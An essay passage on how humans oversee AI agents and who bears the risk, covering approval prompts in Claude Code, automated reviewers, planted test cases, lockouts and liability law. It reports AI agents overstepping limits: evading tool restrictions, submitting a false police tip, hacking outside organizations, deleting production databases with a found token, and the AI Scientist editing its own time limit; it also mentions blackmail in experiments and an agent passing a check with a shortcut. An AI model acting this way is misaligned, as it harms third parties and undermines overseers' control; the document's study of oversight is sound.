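Handing the driving to a machine may widen this gap. In *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), Tripat Gill asked people to imagine a choice between harming themselves and harming a pedestrian. They found harming the pedestrian more acceptable when a self-driving car made the decision than when they were driving themselves, because they held the self-driving car responsible. The difference was smaller when the pedestrian was a child or when there were five pedestrians. Gill's participants imagined a car that needs no supervision. Someone who supervises a partly automated car is still legally responsible for it, but she might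 also feel less responsible for harm it causes.

### Harm on other people's websites

AI agents can cause harm even further from their overseers, on strangers' websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of its Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting past a token or fee restricting access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

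In one case, the company had asked a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police. A filter on the police's side, rather than the model's overseers, had apparently limited the harm.

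CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that the company discovered the tip after more than two months, which means that it told the police within about three weeks of finding out.

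Summer Yue noticed her agent's mistake within minutes because her own emails were disappearing. Anthropic's staff would not see the effects of a false tip on a police website in their own work. Being exposed to the harm therefore gives an overseer information as well as an incentive, and someone who supervises an agent on other people's systems has to get that information in another way. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Yue was following a single agent on her phone, while a company may run thousands of tests with nobody watching them live.

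The victims may not notice either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents that went back to April. Two of the organizations had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and began that review only after a similar incident at OpenAI.

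Anthropic could have kept quiet about the tip, since the police did not know where it came from. By disclosing it, the company exposed itself to criticism it would probably have avoided otherwise. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outside websites even when nobody is watching the models.

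## People who supervise AI agents on their own files, accounts and code

A developer who runs an AI agent on her own computer is an exposed overseer, because she can interrupt the agent while it works and it could delete her files. If exposure makes people better at overseeing AI agents, the effect should appear among these developers. Plenty of data exists on what they do, though most of it comes from a company that sells the agents.

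### What an approval prompt leaves out

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it showed an approval prompt by default before doing either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command, on a single line. The user has to work out what the command will do, which files or accounts it will affect, and whether she asked for that.

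*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If the agent changed the script ten minutes earlier, the user would have to open the file to know what she is approving.

Even a command that the overseer fully understands can be harmless in one plan and destructive in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. This fits the request, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. In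 both cases, an overseer who saw only the final command couldn't tell that the agent had guessed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had not made clear what the action would do, and a better prompt would have helped only in these cases.

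### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

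Many users may well approve actions by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate is weak evidence for it. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect overseer who rejected only harmful actions would approve 99.9%. Users reject 3%, thirty times as many as that overseer would, presumably because they often want something done differently.

The contrast with plans also doesn't show that people read plans more closely, because a plan contains many decisions. Someone who objects to 3% of individual steps, and rejects any plan with a step she dislikes, would reject 39% of 16-step plans without reading them any more closely than commands. Plans probably do get more attention, since they are in plain language and arrive before the work has started.

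### 1,053 testers with nothing of their own to lose

A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

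The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, a separate AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of the testers late in a session.

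The testers and the automated reviewer also tended to miss the same commands. Of the 116 that the reviewer let through, the testers blocked six, or 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have blocked about 16.

This is the most direct measurement so far of how well people use approval prompts, but it cannot show how personal risk affects that. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so none of their own code, data or accounts was at risk. A developer with a year of her own work in the folder might do far better, because she would have more reason to read the prompt and would recognize the names of the files that mattered.

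Anthropic's other comparison does involve people's own work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. With the automated reviewer, the figure was 2.4%.

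These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Developers who keep manual approval may do so because they are working on live systems, where an agent can do more damage. The flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind and 24 of each contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. The system could flag more automated sessions if it also flags dangerous attempts that the automated reviewer blocked.

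Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published both comparisons in an article explaining why it was making automated review the default and promoting the extra work that customers get done that way. But it had earlier reported that the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and warned that the reviewer does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

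### Three explanations for what experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people get used to Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

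These figures compare new users with those who stayed. The study, published in February, covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five or more a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

The rise in auto-approval could be complacency, and a survey of 203 developers gives some support for this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

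Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm, much of which would fall on other people, also approved more without close review for six of the seven types of action.

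All of this is self-reported, and some of the behavior may be sensible. A developer can reasonably skip the prompt for a command she has seen many times, or rely on a test environment that the agent can't leave.

On that view, experienced users are skipping checks that would do little good. In a conversation that Willison published, a member of the Claude Code team recalled reading every prompt "extremely carefully" when the product was new and often refusing, then delegating more as the models improved. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people's interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. People have less reason to check an action in advance if they can undo it.

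If people were economizing well, though, they would keep checking the 0.8%, and how closely they supervised would depend heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues found little sign of this. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as writing documentation and handling security, explained only 2.1%. Developers were somewhat more careful when the stakes were higher, with 21% often approving reading sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools. But 21% is still high for an action that could expose a developer's own passwords.

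Pressure may influence people's approvals as much as judgment does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that, to avoid a lengthy rewrite, they sometimes accepted code without fully understanding it, and 46% feared they would have to answer for such code.

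Anthropic prefers a more favourable explanation, that experienced users have found a better method: they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. The higher interruption rate fits this, but it doesn't show that they intervene more overall. A user who sees ten prompts in a turn and rejects 3% of them would reject at least one in 26% of turns. If she switched to auto-approval, she could object only by interrupting the agent, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would replace only a small part of those lost refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

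In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting an agent, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching and interrupting is probably a good way to get the right program written, but it is less suited to preventing a rare, sudden loss, because the user has to understand the danger before the command runs.

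Complacency, saved effort and a better method may each explain part of the change. The evidence best fits the idea that experienced users supervise the quality of the work about as well as before, or better, but pay less attention to rare disasters. Usage data can't settle this without a count of the harmful actions each kind of user let through.

### Two lost databases

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev, an engineer who runs free data courses, lost the database behind them while supervising Claude Code. As he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he was using the agent to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform acted as if nothing existed and started to build everything again.

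He noticed that the list of new resources was suspiciously long, so he stopped the agent, asked why, and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, and he did not see the agent unpack it and put it in place of the new one. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", because Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. He thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command would have deleted the duplicates if it had used the new state file, but it used the old one and deleted the live course platform, with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

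Grigorev was at the keyboard, had a great deal to lose and had already stopped the agent once that night. He could have stopped it again, but he misjudged the command because he had missed the earlier action that changed its effect. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev had also added the new site to his existing setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent advised keeping them separate.

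Amazon restored everything 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. After the failure, he took precautions that the risk alone had not prompted: he no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, he reviews every plan himself, and he tests his backups daily.

In April, an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any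 authorized program.

The founder, Jer Crane, objected that the deletion had required no confirmation. In his post, copied on Readwise, he says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that the newest backup he could still recover was three months old. According to Tom's Hardware, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, while a deletion by a program took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company had its data back two days later.

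Nobody at PocketOS had a realistic chance to notice and stop the deletion. Crane's livelihood was at risk, but that could have helped only before the deletion, by prompting him to check what the stored token could do. He wrote that the company would never have kept the token there had it known what it allowed. His customers, who temporarily lost their bookings, had even less control.

Like NHTSA's crash data, these two cases leave out the people who stepped in soon enough.

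### A correct answer from one fly

Agents can also do work that looks right at every point where the user checks it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a small light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed, then average across the flies.

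The result fell within the laboratory's tolerance, so the agent passed. When the team reviewed its method, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

This case counts against the idea that users can supervise agents by approving plans. The goal, the expected method and the final number were all sound. The failure happened between the plan and the result, where Passi and Singh say agents have discretion that users often don't see. They also cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The log for this trivial question ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

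Passi and Singh say that companies tend to give users a way to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, but do much less to help them understand the agent and see what it is doing. A scientist whose reputation depends on the fly result has a strong reason to check it, but her motivation doesn't help much if she has to read the whole log to do so.

A well-chosen display can help more. In another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't, he knew within seconds that something was wrong. In the checking model, a plot like this lowers T, the difficulty of the check, so the overseer catches more errors in the same few seconds. But the plot could still look plausible when every label was off by one frame, which could happen when an agent passed data between two programming languages that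 number video frames differently.

### Whether supervision wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents makes people worse at it. The user has to judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe while trying to get her own work done. She approves prompts to avoid delays, starts to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and gradually becomes less familiar with the code. When something goes wrong, she is out of practice and doesn't know the program well enough to find the fault.

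They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents partly on what users approve, and tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could unintentionally favour agents that produce them. Tired users would then find it even easier to approve. This is still a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for mental decline comes from different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. People may also adapt, an objection that Mitchell and colleagues discuss and largely reject. Experienced users interrupt more often, which hints that some people do adapt.

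One proposal is to have each agent overseen by someone who doesn't benefit when its output is approved. This complicates the case for choosing overseers whom the agent could hurt. The developer who would lose most if the agent deleted her project is usually also the one who gains most if it finishes tonight, so she has reason both to read the approval prompt and to click past it. Summer Yue wanted her emails to be safe, but she also wanted a tidy inbox. A hired reviewer with no stake in either would feel less pressure both to check the agent's work and to approve it quickly.

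### An experiment that varies exposure

None of these studies compares people who would bear the loss with otherwise similar people who would not. An experiment could make that comparison without endangering anyone's real work.

Each participant would spend a day building a small program with an agent, so that she would know what was in it and which parts mattered. On the second day, the agent would extend the program while she supervised. Before the agent started that work, the experimenters would randomly assign her to one of three groups.

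| Group | What happens if the agent destroys the program |
|---|---|
| Exposed | She loses a promised $200 |
| Already paid | Nobody loses money, because she has received her $200 |
| Third party | She keeps her $200, but another participant loses $200 |

Everyone would know her program equally well, so a difference between the groups would come from who bears the loss. Among real developers, those who would bear the loss usually also know the program better.

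The agent would propose one destructive command at a random point among about 100 prompts, and some harmless commands that look alarming. The random timing would show whether exposed people stay attentive longer or only start out more attentive. The harmless commands would show whether they judge commands better or just refuse more of them. Participants should also be free to switch the prompts off, since many real users do. Other measurements could follow *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with a simulated agent that exceeds its instructions, which compares how much of the required work gets done, how much of the overreach people block, how many prompts they see and how long they spend intervening.

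If the already-paid group caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the experiment would need about 535 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. The total, about 1,070 people, is close to the size of the study Anthropic has already run. Detecting a doubling would take only about 140 people per group.

The stake has to be large enough to make participants check. With the time costs from the earlier worked example and one harmful command in 100, the checking model predicts that nobody would check with $20 at stake. With $200 at stake, a participant who knew the odds would spend 23 seconds on each prompt and miss 10% of the harmful commands. If exposed participants spent that long but did no better than those already paid, the prompt itself would probably be the problem. If they did better at first but fell to the same 5% after 50 prompts, exposure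 would be useful mainly for short sessions.

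## Designing human oversight around who bears the risk

People who set up AI agents already decide what the overseer reviews, what the agent can do without her, and who bears the harm if it fails. There is at least some evidence on each of these choices, so they don't have to wait for an experiment that settles how much the overseer's exposure to risk helps.

### Asking less often

A designer can respond to reflexive approval by having the agent ask fewer questions. Suppose an overseer has ten minutes a day for an agent that takes 200 actions. If the agent asks about all of them, she has three seconds for each. With T at ten seconds, as in the earlier example, the checking model predicts that she misses 74% of the harmful ones. If the agent asks only about the ten actions that could do lasting damage, she has a minute for each. Those decisions will be harder, but even if T triples to 30 seconds,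 the model predicts that she misses 14% of the harmful ones.

The benefit depends on picking the right ten actions. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible suggests that a short list is feasible, but mistakes in the list are easy to make. At PocketOS, a person could reverse a deletion made through the hosting company's website but not one made by a program, so a list that marked "delete a volume" as reversible would not have prevented the disaster.

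Approving a plan lets the overseer catch a mistaken goal before the agent starts work. There is no good evidence yet that people prevent more harm this way, and plan approval can't catch later failures. The agent that measured a single fruit fly, for example, had a sound plan. A sensible approach is to approve both the plan at the start and each irreversible step just before it runs, with a prompt that describes the loss ("delete the course platform and all student work") instead of the command. The drawback is that the overseer sees less of the routine work and may know the project less well when something goes wrong.

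### What software can stop by itself

Someone or something else then has to review the routine actions. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. But when Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to fool the reviewer, Anthropic reports that it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Because the attacks were designed to fool it, neither figure measures how much it misses in ordinary use.

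Automated review reduces losses most where human review was already poor, because a careful overseer may respond to it by checking less. A reviewer that blocks 89% of harmful actions reduces their frequency from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. In the checking model, an overseer who bears the whole $10,000 loss then shortens her check from 39 seconds to 17, so she saves time but her expected loss stays at $0.20 per action. If she was already approving everything without checking, the same reviewer reduces the expected loss by 89%.

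Handing difficult cases back to a person may limit this new complacency. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A prompt that appears only then is a sign that something unusual is happening.

For some actions, the safest design is to give the user no way to approve them. Anthropic built its reviewer never to permit certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. To go ahead, she has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command herself. This protects her from a careless click but delays her a little when she has a legitimate reason.

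Limits on access protect people even when the reviewer and the overseer both miss the danger, because an agent without a password for the live database can't delete it. These limits have to be set where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues similarly recommend restricting an agent's privileges outside the language model, whereas Summer Yue's instruction to wait was inside it.

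Someone has to work out in advance what the agent will need, and people will bypass limits that are too tight. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

When an agent needs a dangerous power, the designer can often make its use reversible, for example by moving files to a bin instead of deleting them, or by holding emails for ten minutes before they go out. The overseer may read less carefully if she knows she can undo a mistake. Undoing is also possible only if someone notices the mistake in time, so the delay should be longer than the usual gap between her checks.

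### Planted mistakes

An overseer of a reliable agent gets little practice at catching failures and hardly any feedback. Designers can provide both by planting test cases, which are harmless imitations of the failures she is supposed to catch. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional, and she examines the bag again without it.

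Laboratory experiments suggest that planted cases can improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments, including one in which 32 students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. They found 68.0% of the targets normally and 75.6% when the experimenters mixed in extra displays with known targets. False alarms did not rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that the students inspected about as many letters either way, but with the extra displays they looked sooner at letters that resembled the targets planted most often.

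When every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other letter. An overseer who keeps getting fake invoices may therefore become good at spotting them but no better at noticing that the agent has sent a customer list to a stranger.

A quarter of the displays the students saw were planted tests, far more than any employer would tolerate. Airports typically plant threats in 1–4% of bags, and it is much less certain that so few improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not increase the share of cancers found compared with screening by two people.

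Planted cases are better established as a way to measure overseers. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing, which for a typical screener would mean a pass rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

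Screeners did better on planted images than in covert tests, so their scores on planted images overstate their skill. The scores are also imprecise. In the first half-year, it took 93 planted images per screener to tell strong screeners from weak ones with even modest reliability. In the last half-year, it took 189, because average scores had passed 90% and could no longer differ much. Scores may have risen because the screeners improved or because they learned to recognize the images. If 3% of the 100 actions an overseer reviews each day are planted, she needs about seven weeks to reach 100 tests, so an employer who disciplines her after a few misses may be punishing her for bad luck.

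Tests can also lead people to dismiss real threats. A screener who raises an alarm and learns that it wasn't a planted image may assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well. An overseer of an AI agent might similarly come to treat every alarming prompt as another test, so a planted prompt should look like an ordinary one and have no effect if she approves it.

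### Locking out an inattentive overseer

A lockout takes the system away from a person who has stopped supervising it. Carmakers use lockouts because some drivers ignore every warning that has no consequence. Regular users of partial automation find attention reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far more unpleasant, according to earlier research cited in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024).

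Their own study followed the 14 Tesla drivers who learned to fit their distractions between the warnings. Those drivers had fewer lockouts as the month went on, but one was locked out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip 12 times, so the threat of a lockout evidently did little to deter that driver.

A longer penalty might work better. A September 2025 draft of China's safety standard for driver assistance called for the system to disable itself for at least 30 minutes if warnings about the driver's hands or gaze had no effect (Yicai Global, *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*). The final, mandatory standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*).

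Better sensors would help too. To earn a good rating in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a car has to monitor both the driver's gaze and her hands. Autopilot often warned drivers who had a hand on the wheel, and a lockout based on such a crude sensor can shut off the system for people who are paying attention. A lockout can also leave a drunk or sleepy driver to steer without help.

Designers can instead give the driver more to do. Some cars let her make small steering adjustments without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers of such cars were 40–48% less likely than other drivers to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Although this measures only what drivers said they would do, it suggests that sharing the work may reduce the need for penalties.

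Lockouts are safer for most AI agents than for cars, because pausing an agent usually only delays its work. They should depend on whether the overseer misses test cases rather than on signs of activity such as mouse movements, which an overseer can fake as easily as a driver can nudge a steering wheel.

### Choosing the overseer

The user is the right judge when only her own preferences and property are at stake. Nobody else knows which old newsletters she wants to keep, or how much risk of losing them she would accept to save an hour. The designer should make sure that she understands what the agent could destroy and that she can stop it. Beyond that, the designer should mostly leave the choice to her, since she bears the loss if she approves everything unread.

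When an agent can harm other people, the user's judgment is not enough, because she may not know about the harm and she wants the task finished. An independent overseer has less reason to ignore harm if her pay depends neither on the agent's success nor on how many actions she approves. But she knows less about the work. She can see that an agent is about to email a contract to a stranger, but not that the stranger is the client's new lawyer. Oversight therefore works best when the user decides what she wants and the independent overseer judges whether it could hurt anyone else.

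A small organization can't have a second person oversee every action, and it may not need to. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An outsider can do much of the systemic and compliance oversight by reviewing a sample of the agent's records. This review happens too late to prevent the harm it finds, but it may prevent later harm.

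Independence also matters when someone can threaten the overseer. Blackmail like that in Anthropic's experiments works poorly if a second person can stop the agent and the agent can't access that person's correspondence. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or have its work redone. When two people are in charge, each may leave the job to the other, so one should have the duty to act and the other the power to step in.

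### Packing a parachute and jumping with it

A few organizations deliberately expose overseers to danger. American army parachute riggers, who pack and inspect parachutes for other soldiers, must jump at least every three months themselves. *Army Parachute Riggers Strive for Safe Landings* (Witte) reports that riggers who don't are not allowed to pack or inspect parachutes. *Riggers practice parachute packing quality control* (Carter, 2011) describes a Texas unit whose riggers jump every quarter with parachutes they packed. One of them argued that if he wasn't willing to jump with his own parachute, no other soldier should have to.

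Jumping with even a few of the parachutes he packs could give a rigger a strong incentive to pack carefully. One full-time rigger told Witte that he packs 15 parachutes a day, or 3,000 in a 200-day year. If he jumps with four of them, chosen at random, he has a one in 750 chance of getting any particular faulty one. Suppose he values his life at $10 million and has no reserve parachute. Each fault he leaves costs him an expected $13,000, more than the stake at which the overseer in the first row of the earlier table checked for 39 seconds.

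This works only if the rigger doesn't know which parachutes he will use. Carter's riggers packed the parachutes they would wear in the days before their jump, so they could have taken special care with those. Kaiserslautern American's *5th QM riggers paramount to Jump Week* describes a stricter rule at a unit in Germany, where riggers must be able to jump with a parachute they packed "at any given time".

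The army relies on checks and liability as well as fear. Each parachute in Witte's account goes through 13 checks and carries the names of the rigger and the inspectors. Both the packer and the final inspector are liable for a fault, according to JBER's *Warriors paratroopers riggers*. Accidents are rare, but with so many precautions and no comparison group of riggers who never jump, nobody can tell how much the jumping contributes. Jumping evidently doesn't keep the work from becoming routine, since the full-time rigger said "it just becomes the norm."

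Riggers also have advantages that most overseers of AI agents lack. They can inspect the whole parachute, take as long as they need and start again if a fold looks wrong. An overseer who gets one line of code and a few seconds can't protect herself in the same way, so deliberately exposing her to the risk might only add another victim. She may also feel unable to refuse if her employer asks her to accept it.

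It makes more sense to expose the people who design the agent to its risks. Anthropic uses its automated reviewer by default for its own staff's work with Claude Code, where it flagged an agent's commands that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs. A company that could lose its own work to a bad design has both a reason to fix it and the means. But its engineers are unusually skilled users and may never run into the mistakes that trouble a small business.

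### Who should pay

The loss from an agent's failure can fall on the user, on the deployer (the organization that puts the agent to work) or on the builder. Suppose 10,000 small firms use the same agent, and each year one in 100 loses $10,000 to a wrong payment. Each firm expects to lose $100 a year, too little to justify even two hours of an employee's time to prevent it. Together the firms lose $1 million a year. If the builder could prevent 80% of those losses with a $200,000 improvement, the firms would save $800,000 a year. But the builder has little reason to make the improvement unless it has to pay for the losses or expects to lose customers over them.

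Protecting users and overseers may make them careless. In the checking model, an overseer checks less when she bears less of the loss. The best reply to this objection is that whoever controls a risk should be liable for it. A user who gives an agent her bank password against clear instructions controls that risk and should bear it. A deployer should pay if it gives one person more work than she can review, and a builder should pay if its stop button doesn't work. Protection can also have limits. In Denmark, for example, immunity for reporting an incident doesn't cover gross negligence. And protection doesn't always make people careless, since immunity from lawsuits did no measurable harm to patients in American military hospitals.

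Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows this principle closely. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits in a self-driving car and could take over but isn't driving. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and the company that obtained the authorization answers to the regulator. If the car signals her to take over and she doesn't within the time allowed, she loses that immunity. She remains responsible for things the software doesn't control, such as insurance. An earlier law requires the insurer to compensate victims.

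This immunity does little to encourage careless oversight, because a car qualifies only if it can drive safely without anyone monitoring it. A driver who uses a system that needs supervision, such as Tesla's, stays fully liable. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the quality of oversight rather than who bears the risk. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

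Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

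The EU deals with compensation separately. Its revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The rules don't cover a firm's financial losses.

The US Congress has proposals on liability for harm caused by AI but has not passed a law. The newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue the developer of a defective AI system under product liability rules. Third parties have the strongest claim to such protection because they did not choose the agent and cannot stop it. But a deployer can make a sound agent dangerous by giving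 it too much access, so a rule that always made the developer pay would give deployers less reason to be careful.

### An agent with a small firm's email and payments

A hypothetical building-supplies firm has eight employees and an agent that answers email, matches invoices to orders and pays about 100 invoices a month. The owner bears most of the losses, a bookkeeper reviews payments, and an outside accountant looks through the agent's records every month. Nannini and colleagues classify an invoice agent as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness, so Article 14 would usually not require either review.

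| Action | Reviewer | How to stop or undo it | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort and archive email | Owner | The agent can't delete, and the owner can restore anything | Firm |
| Answer a known customer | Automated reviewer | Ten-minute delay before sending | Firm |
| Send a file or write to a new address | Employee who knows the customer | The message stays a draft until she releases it | Firm, or the builder if the agent sends it unreleased |
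| Pay a known supplier up to $500 | Matching software, then the bookkeeper the next morning | The bank caps these payments at $2,000 a day | Firm |
| Pay more, or pay a new account | Bookkeeper, who phones the supplier, then the owner | The agent can prepare the payment but not send it | Firm, or the builder if the agent alters approved details |
| Change its own limits or records | Owner, with an automatic notice to the accountant | The agent has no login for these settings | Firm if the owner loosens them, builder if the agent gets round them |

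The bank's cap protects the firm even if everyone is careless. If the bookkeeper checks the account every working morning, the agent can lose at most $2,000 before she sees it, or $6,000 over a weekend. Turning off weekend payments reduces the weekend maximum to $2,000.

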